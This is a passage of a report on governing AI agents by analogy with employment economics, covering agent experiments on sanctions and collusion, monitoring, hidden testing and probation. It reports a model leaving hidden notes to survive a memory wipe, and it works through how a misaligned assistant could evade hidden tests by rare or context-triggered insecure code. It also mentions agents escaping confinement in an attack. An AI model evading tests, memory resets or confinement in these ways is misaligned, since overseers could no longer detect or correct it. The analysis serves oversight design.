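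In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment, which gave them a reason to contribute less. With the largest model, agents that contributed more received less punishment. Contributing a token costs an agent 0.6 tokens and each punishment point takes away 3, so contributing pays only if each extra token contributed reduces the agent's punishment by more than 0.2 points. For the largest model the reduction was about 0.25 points, so contributing paid slightly, but its agents still contributed no more than they did without punishment. Teo's results are from a working draft, and his software recorded zero punishment whenever it could not read a punishment decision.

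Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found a similar pattern in a wider range of models. He tested twelve models that anyone can download, and could compare nine of them with and without punishment. In four of those nine, the option to punish significantly reduced final contributions, by as much as 53 per cent of a player's tokens. The models that spent most on punishment generally had the largest falls. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

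In an earlier experiment, reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a sanctioning group, whose members could reward and punish one another, or a group without sanctions. Llama 3.3 agents chose the sanctioning group 99.6 per cent of the time and contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens, slightly more than people had in a similar experiment. But the agents rarely punished, giving about 17 rewards for every punishment, whereas people had punished more often than they rewarded.

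Models trained to reason at length did worse. Agents running o1-mini joined the sanctioning group only 28 per cent of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens. Agents running o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting punished more and earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each would have earned if nobody had contributed. These models are now old. Because the agents chose their own group, the results also do not establish the effect of sanctions.

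Players in these games decided for themselves when to punish, and no rule tied punishment to low contributions. In the Cournot market, by contrast, software penalised specific conduct under published rules and gave the firm instructions for recovering. This difference in enforcement may explain much of the difference in results, although the experiments also used different models and tasks. Operators should be wary of giving agents a general power to punish one another.

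### Responding to the cost or to the rule

The penalties in these experiments had no effect outside the simulation. A fine lowered a number in the agent's prompt, and it mattered to the agent only because the prompt also told it to earn as much as possible. A deployed agent may have aims from its training that a fine doesn't affect. The researchers also did not retrain any agent on the penalties it received, so the results don't show whether penalties in training would teach agents to hide what they do.

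Small changes in wording can matter as much as the incentives. Bin Tareaf also had his models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When he swapped the order of the two actions in the prompt, without changing the payoffs, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Other models were unaffected, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

He also tested directly whether models respond to payoffs. In his version of the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of 100 points, and the second player receives 40 points for refusing. A player that wants points should refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it. Only one of the twelve models did this, the only one trained to reason. Another accepted every offer, even 10 points. Newer models reason far more than most of these did, so they may respond better to fines. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* suggests that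 they may also be quicker to free-ride when there are no fines.

Teo tried to separate the effect of a sanction's wording from that of its cost by keeping the cost the same and calling the sanction a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points. Harsher words did not consistently lower contributions, so he concluded that the cost caused the fall in contributions under sanctions. His figures don't support this very well. In the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions ranged from 5.9 to 10.7 tokens depending on the word, a wider gap than the 2.2-token fall he attributes to the sanction. The 7-billion-parameter model contributed slightly more when the sanction was called a fee than when there was no sanction. He also never varied the cost, which would have tested its effect more directly.

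The Cournot study leaves the same question open. Firms under enforcement received fines, a personal status report and advice on how to recover, all together, while the written prohibition contained none of these. The firms may have calculated that dividing the market was no longer profitable, or they may have followed advice that the prompt repeated every round. If agents respond to penalties, an operator has to get the detection probability and the sanction right. If they respond to instructions, a clear notice may be enough for now, but it could stop working when the operator changes the model or the prompt.

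A better comparison would change only the size of the fine and otherwise give every firm the same notice, without the advice to diversify. The software would detect every round of market division, and the notice would state the actual fine.

| Fine, as a share of the round's profit | Cost to the firm | Gain from dividing the market instead of competing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $356 |
| 10% | $180 | $176 |
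| 30% | $540 | −$184 |
| 60% | $1,080 | −$724 |

Firms that weigh the fine against the profit from dividing the market should continue when the fine is 10 per cent and stop when it is 30 per cent. Firms that respond only to being told the rule should behave the same way in all four rows. If collusion declined steadily as the fine rose, the firms would be reacting to larger numbers without working out whether dividing the market was still profitable. In further runs, the software could deduct the same fines without mentioning any rule, to test whether firms learn from the losses alone.

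The researchers should repeat each condition with several wordings and models, and judge the results by prices. If the results vary as much between runs as the collusion tiers did, reliably detecting a difference of half a tier would take about 63 runs per condition.

### More enforcement or better institutions

Pierucci and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably restrain agents under pressure to earn profits, and that an operator should attach automatic consequences to public evidence. In the workshop position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that societies of agents need more than additional punishment, because sanctions need surrounding institutions that make them interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. They warn that one punishment can provoke another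 in a cascade, and that groups may be unable to restore cooperation after it breaks down.

The experiments partly support this view. Punishment in the public goods games was hard to interpret because it was anonymous and often fell on the players who had contributed most. Backfire was disproportionate because one rejected report was enough to remove an honest agent. In the marketing environment, when agents were told to win at all costs, Backfire removed about as many violators as the escalating rule but roughly twice as many compliant agents.

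Penalties are harder to reverse without giving bad agents an opening, because the escalation that stops bad agents from restoring their reputations also makes it very difficult for a careless but honest agent to recover. Under the simple reliability formula, an honest agent that files three false reports by mistake needs six confirmed reports to return to its starting reliability. Under the escalating formula with a multiplier of 3, it needs 36, which it would probably never reach in a 15-round simulation.

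Enforcement and repair are compatible in principle. The governance graph in the Cournot market began with a warning, raised fines in steps and offered a path to recovery. But the software issued 427 fines and only 30 credits in 90 runs, and Pierucci and colleagues did not report how the graph would have performed without credits. Running it with and without them would show whether the chance of recovery reduces collusion or only lowers the penalty for violations.

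Legitimacy is the least clear of the four requirements. People may obey an authority because they accept its right to rule, but nobody has shown that language models obey for that reason. Legitimacy may matter more for the people affected by the agents. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that as long as people bear the consequences of what AI agents do, people should have a say in the values built into the agents' institutions.

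*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes comparing matched populations of agents that have the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. Such a comparison is very difficult with people, because countries or companies with different institutions also differ in their members, wealth and history. By varying several rules at once, researchers could also find rules that work well alone but badly together.

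Törnberg's main example is scientific publishing by AI agents. Agents in one population might have to review other agents' papers before they could submit their own, while agents in another would review only voluntarily. Researchers could plant known errors in some papers and count how many the reviewers caught. They would also look for superficial reviews and for agents that agreed to approve one another's work. Törnberg wants to measure what a population achieves separately from whether it stays within its authorised purposes, because a rule could help a population achieve more while making it less likely to stay within those purposes. He has built MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents, to show how researchers could program such rules and record what happens under them, but he has not yet published results from it.

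Even populations that run the same model may not be perfectly matched, because agents usually learn the rules from their prompts, and changing a rule also changes the wording. Bin Tareaf found that wording alone can greatly change a result. Researchers would need to word each rule in several ways and repeat the comparison with different models. Törnberg adds that experiments can show whether agents keep to their assigned objectives, but that people still have to decide whether those objectives are legitimate.

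## How employers manage people they can only partly monitor

Employers have never had a full record of what their workers do. A manager may see a finished report but not how carefully an employee wrote it. Many features of employment, including fixed wages, the threat of dismissal and rules against outside work, make sense as responses to this problem. Economists have been working out the reasoning since the 1970s, and researchers have also studied what happened when employers and governments began to watch people more closely.

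### Paying for anything that reveals effort

In the earlier mining example, the owner had to offer the miner a $30 bonus for a large find, at an average cost of $20, to get effort that cost him $10. Suppose she also sends a foreman to check on him. The foreman finds the miner at work 90 per cent of the time if he works hard and 60 per cent of the time if he idles, because an idle miner often hears the foreman coming. The owner now pays the bonus only if the find is large and the foreman saw the miner working. The miner's chance of earning it is 60 per cent if he works hard and 20 per cent if he idles, so a bonus of $25 is enough. The bonus then costs the owner $15 on average, and the miner's agency rent falls from $10 to $5.

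The foreman is useful even though an idle miner usually fools him. He would be useless only if he were equally likely to report the miner at work whether or not the miner was working. If that likelihood were 90 per cent, the bonus would have to rise to about $33 and would still cost $20 on average.

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved a general version of this result for workers who dislike risk. As in Ray's model, the employer has to compensate such workers for pay that depends partly on luck. An employer who could see effort perfectly would avoid this cost by paying a fixed amount for the right effort and penalising anything less. For an employer who can't, and who doesn't mind risk herself, the best payment s satisfies

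1/U′(s) = λ + μ(fₐ/f).

Here U′(s) is the extra satisfaction the worker would get from one more dollar, f is the probability of the evidence the employer has seen, and fₐ is how fast that probability rises with effort. The constants λ and μ are positive. Pay therefore rises with evidence that hard work makes more likely. A signal is useful in the contract exactly when it changes the ratio fₐ/f, meaning that it gives information about effort that the result does not.

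Signals about luck can also pass this test. In Holmström's example, a repairman's care affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down, but a part outside his control can also fail. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when that part was outside his control, even if the machine ran for the same time.

*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* says economists consider this principle the most robust result in the study of moral hazard. Researchers have even judged chief executives' pay by whether companies left out informative signals when setting it. But Holmström assumed that signals cost nothing to collect or write into a contract, and he did not show how much any signal is worth. He suggested that an employer could save money by investigating only bad results, or a random selection of cases.

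This results from the incentive structure and one human trait, the dislike of risk. The miner would earn his rent even if he didn't dislike risk, because the owner can't pay him less than zero.

### Why many workers get a fixed wage

Many employers pay a fixed wage and ignore the informative signals they have, which is odd if every such signal belongs in the contract. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recounts how he moved from models of pay for performance to broader ones in which employees have several tasks and firms rely heavily on things other than money.

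Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, began with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests can measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus for test scores makes teachers work harder on basic skills, and some of that work comes out of the time they would have spent on the rest. In their model, the best bonus for the measured task is

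(v₁ − dv₂) / (1 + R),

where v₁ and v₂ are the values of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. R depends on how noisy the measure is and how much the worker dislikes risk, and it is zero if the measure is perfect.

Suppose an extra hour of teaching is worth $30 to pupils if spent on tested skills and $40 if spent on untested ones. If each extra hour on tested skills takes half an hour from untested ones, the best bonus is $10 an hour, even with a perfect test. If it takes 45 minutes, the best bonus is zero. If it takes the full hour, the formula gives −$10, which is a penalty for good scores. A teacher could respond to that by letting scores fall, so the school should again pay no bonus.

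This doesn't contradict Holmström's earlier result, because in that model the worker made only one kind of effort. With two kinds, a test score can be informative about one of them and still do harm when pay depends on it. Teachers can also raise scores without doing any of the work. Holmström and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

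They use the same argument to explain why contracts for renovating a house rarely penalise lateness, although delays are common and easy to measure. A builder facing such a penalty would rush and give less care and advice, which the homeowner can't easily measure. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so their quality is easier to specify and check, and contracts for them often include penalties for lateness.

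An employer that avoids bonuses can direct effort in other ways. It can forbid competing activities, which makes the wanted work more attractive without rewarding it. A salesperson on commission can safely be free to run errands during the day, whereas an official on a fixed salary needs rules about working hours. The employer can also give easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones.

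Employers can also let the person running a business own it. In American fast-food chains, franchisees who owned their restaurants paid the chain at most 10 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses some of its future value, so the chain can let franchisees keep most of the revenue without encouraging neglect. A manager on a strong sales bonus wouldn't have that reason to look after the business.

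Holmström and Milgrom's result comes from the structure of incentives. Anyone who divides limited effort between rewarded and unrewarded work has a reason to neglect the unrewarded part, so a teacher rewarded for test scores may neglect what the tests leave out even without resenting them. But Holmström and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage also assumes that people enjoy work up to a point, and so will do a reasonable amount of it without a bonus.

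### Making the job worth keeping

Workers on a fixed wage may still work hard because they fear losing their jobs. Dismissal punishes a worker only if the job is better than what the worker would have without it. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) worked out how much better the job has to be.

Let e be how much worse off a year's effort makes the worker. A worker who shirks avoids that effort, but the employer catches shirkers at a rate of q a year and dismisses them. If q is 2, for example, the employer takes six months on average to catch a shirker. Let J be how much better off the worker is with the job than without it, counting the future as well as the present. Over a short time t, shirking gains the worker et and carries a chance qt of losing J. The worker therefore does at least as well by working if qJ is at least e, or equivalently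 if J is at least e/q.

The value of the job comes from the pay premium, p, which is the amount by which the yearly wage exceeds the effort cost plus the worker's alternative. Later premiums count for less because of the interest rate, r, and because jobs end for unrelated reasons at a rate of b a year. A premium of p a year is therefore worth p/(r + b) in total. Setting this equal to e/q gives

p = e(r + b)/q.

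The table uses an effort cost of 1, an interest rate of 0.05 and a separation rate of 0.15.

| Detection rate a year, q | Average time until a shirker is caught | Value the job must have, J | Pay premium, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 10 weeks | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 1 week | 0.02 | 0.004 |

If a year's effort costs the worker $10,000, better monitoring cuts the premium, which is an agency rent, from $4,000 in the first row to $40 in the last.

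The worker's alternative depends on what other employers pay. If they all pay a premium, wages are too high for everyone who wants a job to find one, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly. The lecture slides *Efficiency Wages* (Acemoglu, 2024) show that, across the whole market, the wage must exceed the effort cost plus the income of an unemployed person by (e/q)(r + b/u), where u is the unemployment rate. With a detection rate of 5, this gap is 0.31 when unemployment is 10 per cent and 0.61 when it is 5 per cent. As unemployment approaches zero, the required wage rises without limit, because a dismissed worker would find another job immediately.

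Instead of paying a premium, an employer could ask for a deposit that the worker would lose if caught shirking. In the first row of the table, the deposit would have to equal two years' effort cost, which many people could not raise. A dishonest employer could also make false accusations to keep it. Akerlof and Katz studied firms whose workers post no explicit bond, and found that in several simplified cases it was cheaper to pay a premium than to accept shirking early in the contract.

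The derivation of the premium would be the same for any worker who compares the effort saved by shirking with the value of the job, and it uses no psychology. It assumes that the worker would lose something if dismissed and looks far enough ahead to take that loss into account.

### What happened when monitoring improved

These theories imply that closer monitoring changes both how people behave and which institutions employers use. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect on behaviour in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money, typically about $8,800 each. A village project normally had a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. Officials in 283 of the villages, chosen randomly by subdistrict, learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited.

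Olken measured the missing money without relying on the auditors. His engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and his team asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The team then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. They also built several test roads to allow for materials that are lost even when builders are honest.

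Across the study, an average of 24 per cent of spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, or roughly $700 on a typical project, but almost 20 per cent was still missing in the audited villages. The auditors mostly found faults in procedure, not proof of theft, and prosecutions were rare. The chance of detecting theft was therefore far below 100 per cent, even when an audit was certain. Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests that they replaced some of the theft with another kind of corruption.

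Monitoring by villagers achieved less. In some villages, Olken distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40 per cent. Less wage money went missing, but the invitations had no effect on missing materials. Because materials made up about three-quarters of spending, the overall reduction was small and could have been due to chance. Villagers had their own wages to protect, but each could leave checking the materials to others. Anonymous comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools distributed them, which kept village leaders from steering the forms to their supporters.

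Most of this fits an explanation based on incentives, since officials stole less when theft became riskier. Human psychology probably also contributed to the sanction, because the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, and a public reading matters more to officials who care what their neighbours think.

American trucking shows how better monitoring can change an institution. If speeding on a long trip saves a driver $50 worth of time but costs $80 in fuel and wear, a driver who owns the truck will keep to a sensible speed. An employee driving the company's truck doesn't pay the $80, so he will speed unless the company can find out. Driver ownership solves this problem, but it also gives the driver more power to bargain with the company over loads and terms.

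From the late 1980s, many trucks acquired on-board computers that could record how they were driven. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, Baker and Hubbard (2004) found that drivers more often owned the trucks used for long hauls, where they had the most opportunity to drive badly unobserved. Driver ownership fell as the computers spread, particularly on long hauls. In an earlier version of the paper, Baker and Hubbard (2000) also found that drivers who didn't own their trucks drove better with the computers than without them.

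Baker and Hubbard's *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), which covers 1987 to 1997, found that the computers' effect depended on the kind of information they supplied. Features that improved drivers' incentives led more companies to carry goods in their own trucks, while features that helped put trucks to better use led more companies to hire outside carriers. Companies chose where to install the computers, so this evidence is weaker than Olken's experiment, but the pattern across short and long hauls is what the theory predicts. The explanation also requires no special psychology, since a company that could check how its employees drove had less reason to make them own the trucks.

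### When people perform worse under observation

Closer monitoring can also reduce performance. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a mobile phone factory in China where an open floor let managers see every production line. Observers he placed among the workers found that workers had developed faster ways to assemble phones but went back to the official method when a manager came near. He then ran an experiment in which curtains hid some of the lines, and performance on those lines rose by roughly 10 to 15 per cent.

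Part of the explanation is psychological. *The Transparency Trap* (Harvard Business Review, 2014) reports Bernstein's finding that such openness can make employees feel vulnerable. They then hide anything unusual to avoid explaining it, and may stop experimenting.

However, workers could have reason to do the same even without such feelings. If a new method saves a worker five minutes an hour but takes 20 minutes to justify whenever a manager notices it, using it openly loses time when managers come by more often than every four hours. Workers may also expect managers to raise the target once they see how fast the line can go, which is the ratchet effect described earlier. The study doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from relief at being unobserved and how much from removing these penalties on useful experiments. The distinction matters because a factory could remove the penalties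 while leaving the floor open.

Better evidence for a purely psychological drawback comes from a laboratory experiment in *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004). Each agent had 120 points and chose how many to give to a principal, who received double that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum, which was 10 points in one version. A selfish agent would give nothing without the minimum and exactly 10 with it, so a principal who expected selfishness should have imposed it.

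Most principals left their agents free to choose, and those who did fared better on average. In the version with a minimum of 10, agents gave about 23 points when the principal left them free to choose and about 17.5 when the principal imposed the minimum. Incentives can't explain this difference, because an agent who would freely have given 20 points could still give 20 under the minimum, at the same cost and with the same benefit to the principal. Some agents evidently gave less because they took the restriction as a sign of distrust.

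The size of this effect varies with the setting, and it can disappear when a minimum applies to both sides. That fits the psychological explanation, since a rule that binds everyone is less insulting. The experiment tested a restriction rather than monitoring, so it doesn't show that people work less merely because someone keeps a record.

### When an employer gains by seeing less

Knowing more can leave an employer worse off even when its workers don't care how much it knows. Crémer (1995) showed in *Arm's Length Relationships* that easier access to information about performance can weaken incentives by making a principal's threats less credible.

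Suppose an employer hires 100 people, of whom 50 are able. The other 50 always fail at their first project. Able workers succeed 80 per cent of the time if they make an effort and 40 per cent of the time if they don't. Making an effort lowers their payoff by 1 point, and keeping the job raises it by 5. If the employer sees only results, it dismisses everyone who fails, because new recruits are more likely to be able than those who failed. Effort raises an able worker's chance of staying by 40 percentage points, which is worth 2 points, so the able workers make the effort and 40 projects succeed.

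Now suppose the employer can easily learn which workers are able. It would lose by dismissing an able worker over one failure, so it keeps all 50. The able workers expect this and stop making the effort, so only 20 projects succeed. After replacing the workers it dismissed, the employer can expect 75 able workers in the next round instead of 70, but this doesn't make up for losing half of its successes. The information would do no harm if the employer could commit to dismissing anyone who failed, whatever else it learned. A later paper, *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009), shows that in a setting without hidden effort, cutting the flow of information can also give an agent more reason to reveal what it knows.

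Monitoring can also do harm when the employer depends on a worker's judgement. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguished between seeing the consequences of an expert's action and seeing the action itself. In his model, experts want to appear able. If the employer can see their actions, they have a reason to ignore their own information and do what the employer would expect an able expert to do.

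For example, an analyst has to recommend A or B, and A is the right choice 70 per cent of the time. Half of all analysts are able and always receive correct information, while the rest receive it 60 per cent of the time. No analyst knows which kind they are. Analysts who follow their information are right 80 per cent of the time on average.

If the employer judges analysts only by whether their recommendations turn out well, analysts look most able when they follow the information. But if results take years and the employer judges the recommendations themselves, A looks better. Able analysts recommend A 70 per cent of the time and the others 54 per cent, so an analyst who recommends A has a 56 per cent chance of being able, compared with 39 per cent for one who recommends B. Every analyst then has a reason to recommend A whatever the information suggests. If they all do, they are right only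 70 per cent of the time, and the employer learns nothing about who is able. Prat identifies the conditions under which an employer would do better by committing not to observe what an employee does.

Seeing only the consequences can also harm the principal when some mistakes are worse than others, as Fox and Van Weelden showed in *Costly transparency*. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance that a bridge is unsafe. Closing a safe bridge costs $1 million, and leaving an unsafe one open costs $10 million. An inspector who wants to be right as often as possible will leave the bridge open because it is probably safe, even though the expected cost is $1.5 million, compared with $0.85 million for closing it.

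The analyst and the inspector respond to how others will judge them, so their mistakes also come from incentives. This kind of model applies to any expert whose future depends on appearing able, even one who feels no pride or shame, but it leaves out effort. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* contrasts it with Holmström's model of career concerns, in which workers try harder the more their employer sees. An employer worried about idleness therefore has reason to watch the work, but one that needs candid advice may do better to wait for the results.

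## Which employment institutions carry over to AI agents

Employers pay wage premiums, put new staff on probation and promote people slowly, partly because they see so little of how anyone works. That reason is weaker for a company that runs AI agents, because it can store every command they issue. But the company may still need some of these institutions, because they also divide power or determine who pays for a mistake, which a fuller record cannot do.

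### How much more an operator can see

Operators have far better records of their agents than employers have of their employees. No employer has anything comparable to an agent's log, and most employees would refuse to provide it.

AI agents are harder for a principal to understand than human employees. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a principal sees an agent through recorded traces and has no direct access to its internal condition. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that the common law requires a human agent to pass on important facts that the agent knows or should know, but that researchers can't yet reliably determine what an AI agent knows. A manager who hears a weak excuse can also draw on decades of experience with people, and nobody has that much experience with a new model.

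Operators can therefore monitor agents more fully for conduct that a program can recognise in a log, such as skipping a required test. It is doubtful that they can do so for conduct that takes judgement to recognise. If an agent sets 10,000 prices for an online shop, the log will show every price but not whether the prices were sensible.

### Rerunning, copying and resetting

Companies can rerun an agent to investigate why it did something, whereas they can only ask an employee what he would have done in other circumstances. Suppose an agent opened a password file while a repair ticket was open, and the company wants to know whether the ticket was the reason. If the company saved the agent's instructions, memory and working environment, it can restore them to their state just before the agent opened the file, then run 100 copies with the ticket and 100 without it. If 90 copies open the file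 with the ticket and 5 open it without, the ticket explains most of the behaviour. If 90 open it in both groups, the agent would probably have opened it anyway. Reruns are informative only if the company has kept the same version of the model and can imitate any outside services the agent was using.

A company can also test one copy and deploy another, or erase an agent's memory between tasks. Game theorists say an agent has imperfect recall if it forgets something it once knew. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, explain that forgetting matters for testing because an agent that remembers its tests may work out that its next task is real. This is why Chen and colleagues had the principal erase the agent's memory between tests.

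Erasing an agent's memory completely can be difficult. Hadfield and Koh report that a Claude model, expecting a memory wipe during safety testing, tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself. A reset therefore has to cover every file and message the agent could have written.

### Paying to simulate an agent

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, ask how trust changes when one party can pay to find out what an AI agent will do. In their example, Alice considers letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it cheats, she loses her savings and Bobble gains $150,000. If Alice can't check what the assistant will do, she expects Bobble to cheat and keeps her money in the bank, so neither gains anything.

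Bobble then shares enough of its source code for Alice to simulate the assistant, at a cost of $7,000. When she simulates, she trusts the assistant only if it cooperates in the simulation. This creates a new equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever Bobble would have cheated, so it breaks even when Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating and $150,000 by cheating if Alice trusts the assistant without simulating, so cheating and cooperating pay equally when she does that one time in six and simulates the other five. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

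As in the inspection game, the cost of checking sets the violation rate. If a simulation cost $1,000, Bobble would cheat only 1 per cent of the time, but Alice would simulate as often as before. The old outcome also remains possible, because if Alice is sure that Bobble will cheat, she has no reason to pay for a simulation. The calculation also assumes that Bobble can't tell that it is in a simulation, or can't act on that knowledge. Otherwise it would cooperate in the simulation and cheat afterwards.

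### Trials that look like real work

Hidden tests can catch some misaligned agents and restrain the rest. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both effects with a coding assistant that has an even chance of being misaligned. A company gives the assistant 1,000 tests and uses it for 10,000 real tasks only if it never writes insecure code in a test. A misaligned assistant scores 1 point for each insecure program it delivers after deployment, and nothing otherwise. It can't distinguish tests from real tasks or remember earlier tasks, so it has to choose a single probability, p, of writing insecure code on any task.

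Its chance of passing every test is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. If it passes, it delivers 10,000p insecure programs on average, so its expected score is 10,000p(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Chance of insecure code on each task | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | Insecure programs if deployed | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.05% | 61% | 5 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.2% | 14% | 20 | 2.7 |
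| 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |

A misaligned assistant does best if it writes insecure code about 0.1 per cent of the time. The tests then catch it 63 per cent of the time, and if it gets through, it delivers about 10 insecure programs instead of 10,000. A pass is still fairly weak evidence of good aims, since about 27 per cent of the assistants that pass are misaligned. With 2,000 tests, a misaligned assistant would write insecure code half as often. It would deliver about five insecure programs if deployed, but would pass as often as before.

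If the assistant recognises every test, it writes secure code in all of them and insecure code in all 10,000 real tasks. The tests can also fail if it recognises none of them but can tell that some tasks are real, perhaps because they contain live customer data that the company would never put in a test. Once such tasks make up more than about one real task in 1,000, the assistant does best to write insecure code only in them. If they make up 1 per cent of real tasks, it delivers 100 insecure programs, and adding more tests doesn't help.

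The method also depends on reviewers who can recognise insecure code. If an assistant knows of a flaw that reviewers always miss, it can put that flaw in every program it writes, including those written for tests, and still pass.

An agent can defeat a test without reasoning about it. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to avoid fast replication and checked for it in certain test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in all others.

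A company may not be able to calculate how a capable agent would respond to a more realistic set of tests. Tewolde and colleagues explain that finding the best strategy for a forgetful agent is computationally hard in general, and a popular commercial solver failed on all but tiny problems. Other methods were much faster, but they search for strategies that no single change would improve, and these may not be the best.

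### Pay, dismissal and promotion

A pay premium deters shirking only if the worker values the job, and it is needed only if the worker could otherwise shirk unseen. If a program can spot misconduct within seconds, the premium needed to deter it would be close to zero. An AI agent also has no wage to lose, and Kolt doubts that developers should give it a reason to care about one. An agent that valued money would have a new conflict of interest with its principal, and one that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

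A company can instead treat dismissal as routine and stop a copy whenever it has doubts, without proving fault. Kolt warns that this could cause large losses if the agent has a critical role. A company that depends on an agent should therefore keep a tested substitute ready. Many failures also have nothing to do with motivation. As Kolt points out, an agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case lacks competence, so a premium would not have improved its answer.

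Promotion and reputation depend on whoever earned a good record also doing the next job. Employers rely on job titles and references because they never saw most of the earlier work. Full logs make these much less necessary, and agents build up a record quickly. If 500 copies of an agent each complete 20 tasks in a day, their employer has evidence from 10,000 tasks. If it finds no violations and the agents aren't acting strategically, the true violation rate is probably below 0.03 per cent.

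Törnberg argues that reputation is a weaker incentive for agents because operators can copy, replace or reconfigure them. A model update can change an agent's behaviour without changing its name. A company using agents should therefore attach each record to a specific combination of model, instructions and tools, and start a new record when any of them changes. Törnberg would hold accountable the people or organisations that operate the agents, whose reputations last. Wider permissions, the nearest thing to a promotion, also allow misconduct that an agent's old tasks did not, so a clean record in those tasks is limited evidence of how it will behave in the new ones.

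### Probation, divided duties and reports

Probation relies on the assumption that few people can hide bad habits for months, but software can delay bad behavior for much longer. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues give the example of HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but later rejected them, because the restriction took effect only several months after a software update. A company with full logs knows what an agent did during its trial period, but not what it will do afterwards.

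A company can respond by keeping the agent on probation for as long as it runs, with hidden tests mixed into its real work. It can also release the agent's work gradually. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee writes that software companies already release new code to perhaps 1 per cent of users first, and he would do the same with code written by agents.

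Separation of duties divides a transaction between employees. For example, one orders goods and another approves the payment, so a thief needs an accomplice. This assumes that two people with separate careers will hesitate to conspire. With AI agents, logging removes the need for a second party whose only job is to create a paper trail. But letting one agent control a whole transaction is still dangerous, and a second copy of the same model may share the first agent's faults.

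The company can divide permissions as well as roles. Understanding AI points out that this is easier with agents than with employees, who need access for all the different tasks they do in a week. A company can create a separate copy of an agent for each task, confine it to a virtual machine that holds only the files it needs, and delete it afterward. A person or a different model can then approve the result. A reader objected that these controls work only if the agent can't break out of confinement or talk people into approving its work. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate carried out the Hugging Face attack, which supports the objection about confinement. Narrow permissions still limit the damage from careless or less capable agents, but the company also has to test the barriers.

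Reporting by colleagues assumes they see things managers miss and will speak up if nobody can punish them for it. An operator with full logs already has most of the raw information another agent could provide, but an agent working on the same task may understand it better and notice, for example, that a summary leaves out a failed test. In the Hugging Face incident, an early report from any of the agents that stayed out of the attack could have warned OpenAI.

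Kolt asks whether an agent appointed by another agent should report only to that agent or also to the person in charge. Reports of misconduct should go to the person, since a supervising agent could otherwise suppress complaints about itself. The company should hide these reports from the other agents and, as with confessions, avoid penalising the reports in training. Kolt also warns that having agents monitor other agents may lead people to rely on agents more heavily, so a failure of the monitoring agents could do widespread harm.

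### Liability, privacy and discretion

Personal liability depends on workers having money, a licence or their freedom to lose. Logs make it easier to establish which agent acted, but they don't give the agent anything to lose.

The law can hold the principal liable instead, and *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes two grounds for this. Suppose a clinic doesn't check that a general-purpose agent is suitable before choosing it to handle prescriptions. If the agent makes a dangerous error, the clinic may be liable for negligent selection. If the agent passes part of the work to another agent, and that agent makes the error, a claim of negligent supervision is more likely. Full logs could then be used as evidence against the clinic if they contained warnings it had ignored.

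Some reasons for giving employees privacy depend on feelings that nobody has shown AI agents to have, such as resentment at being distrusted. Others depend only on incentives and could apply to agents too.

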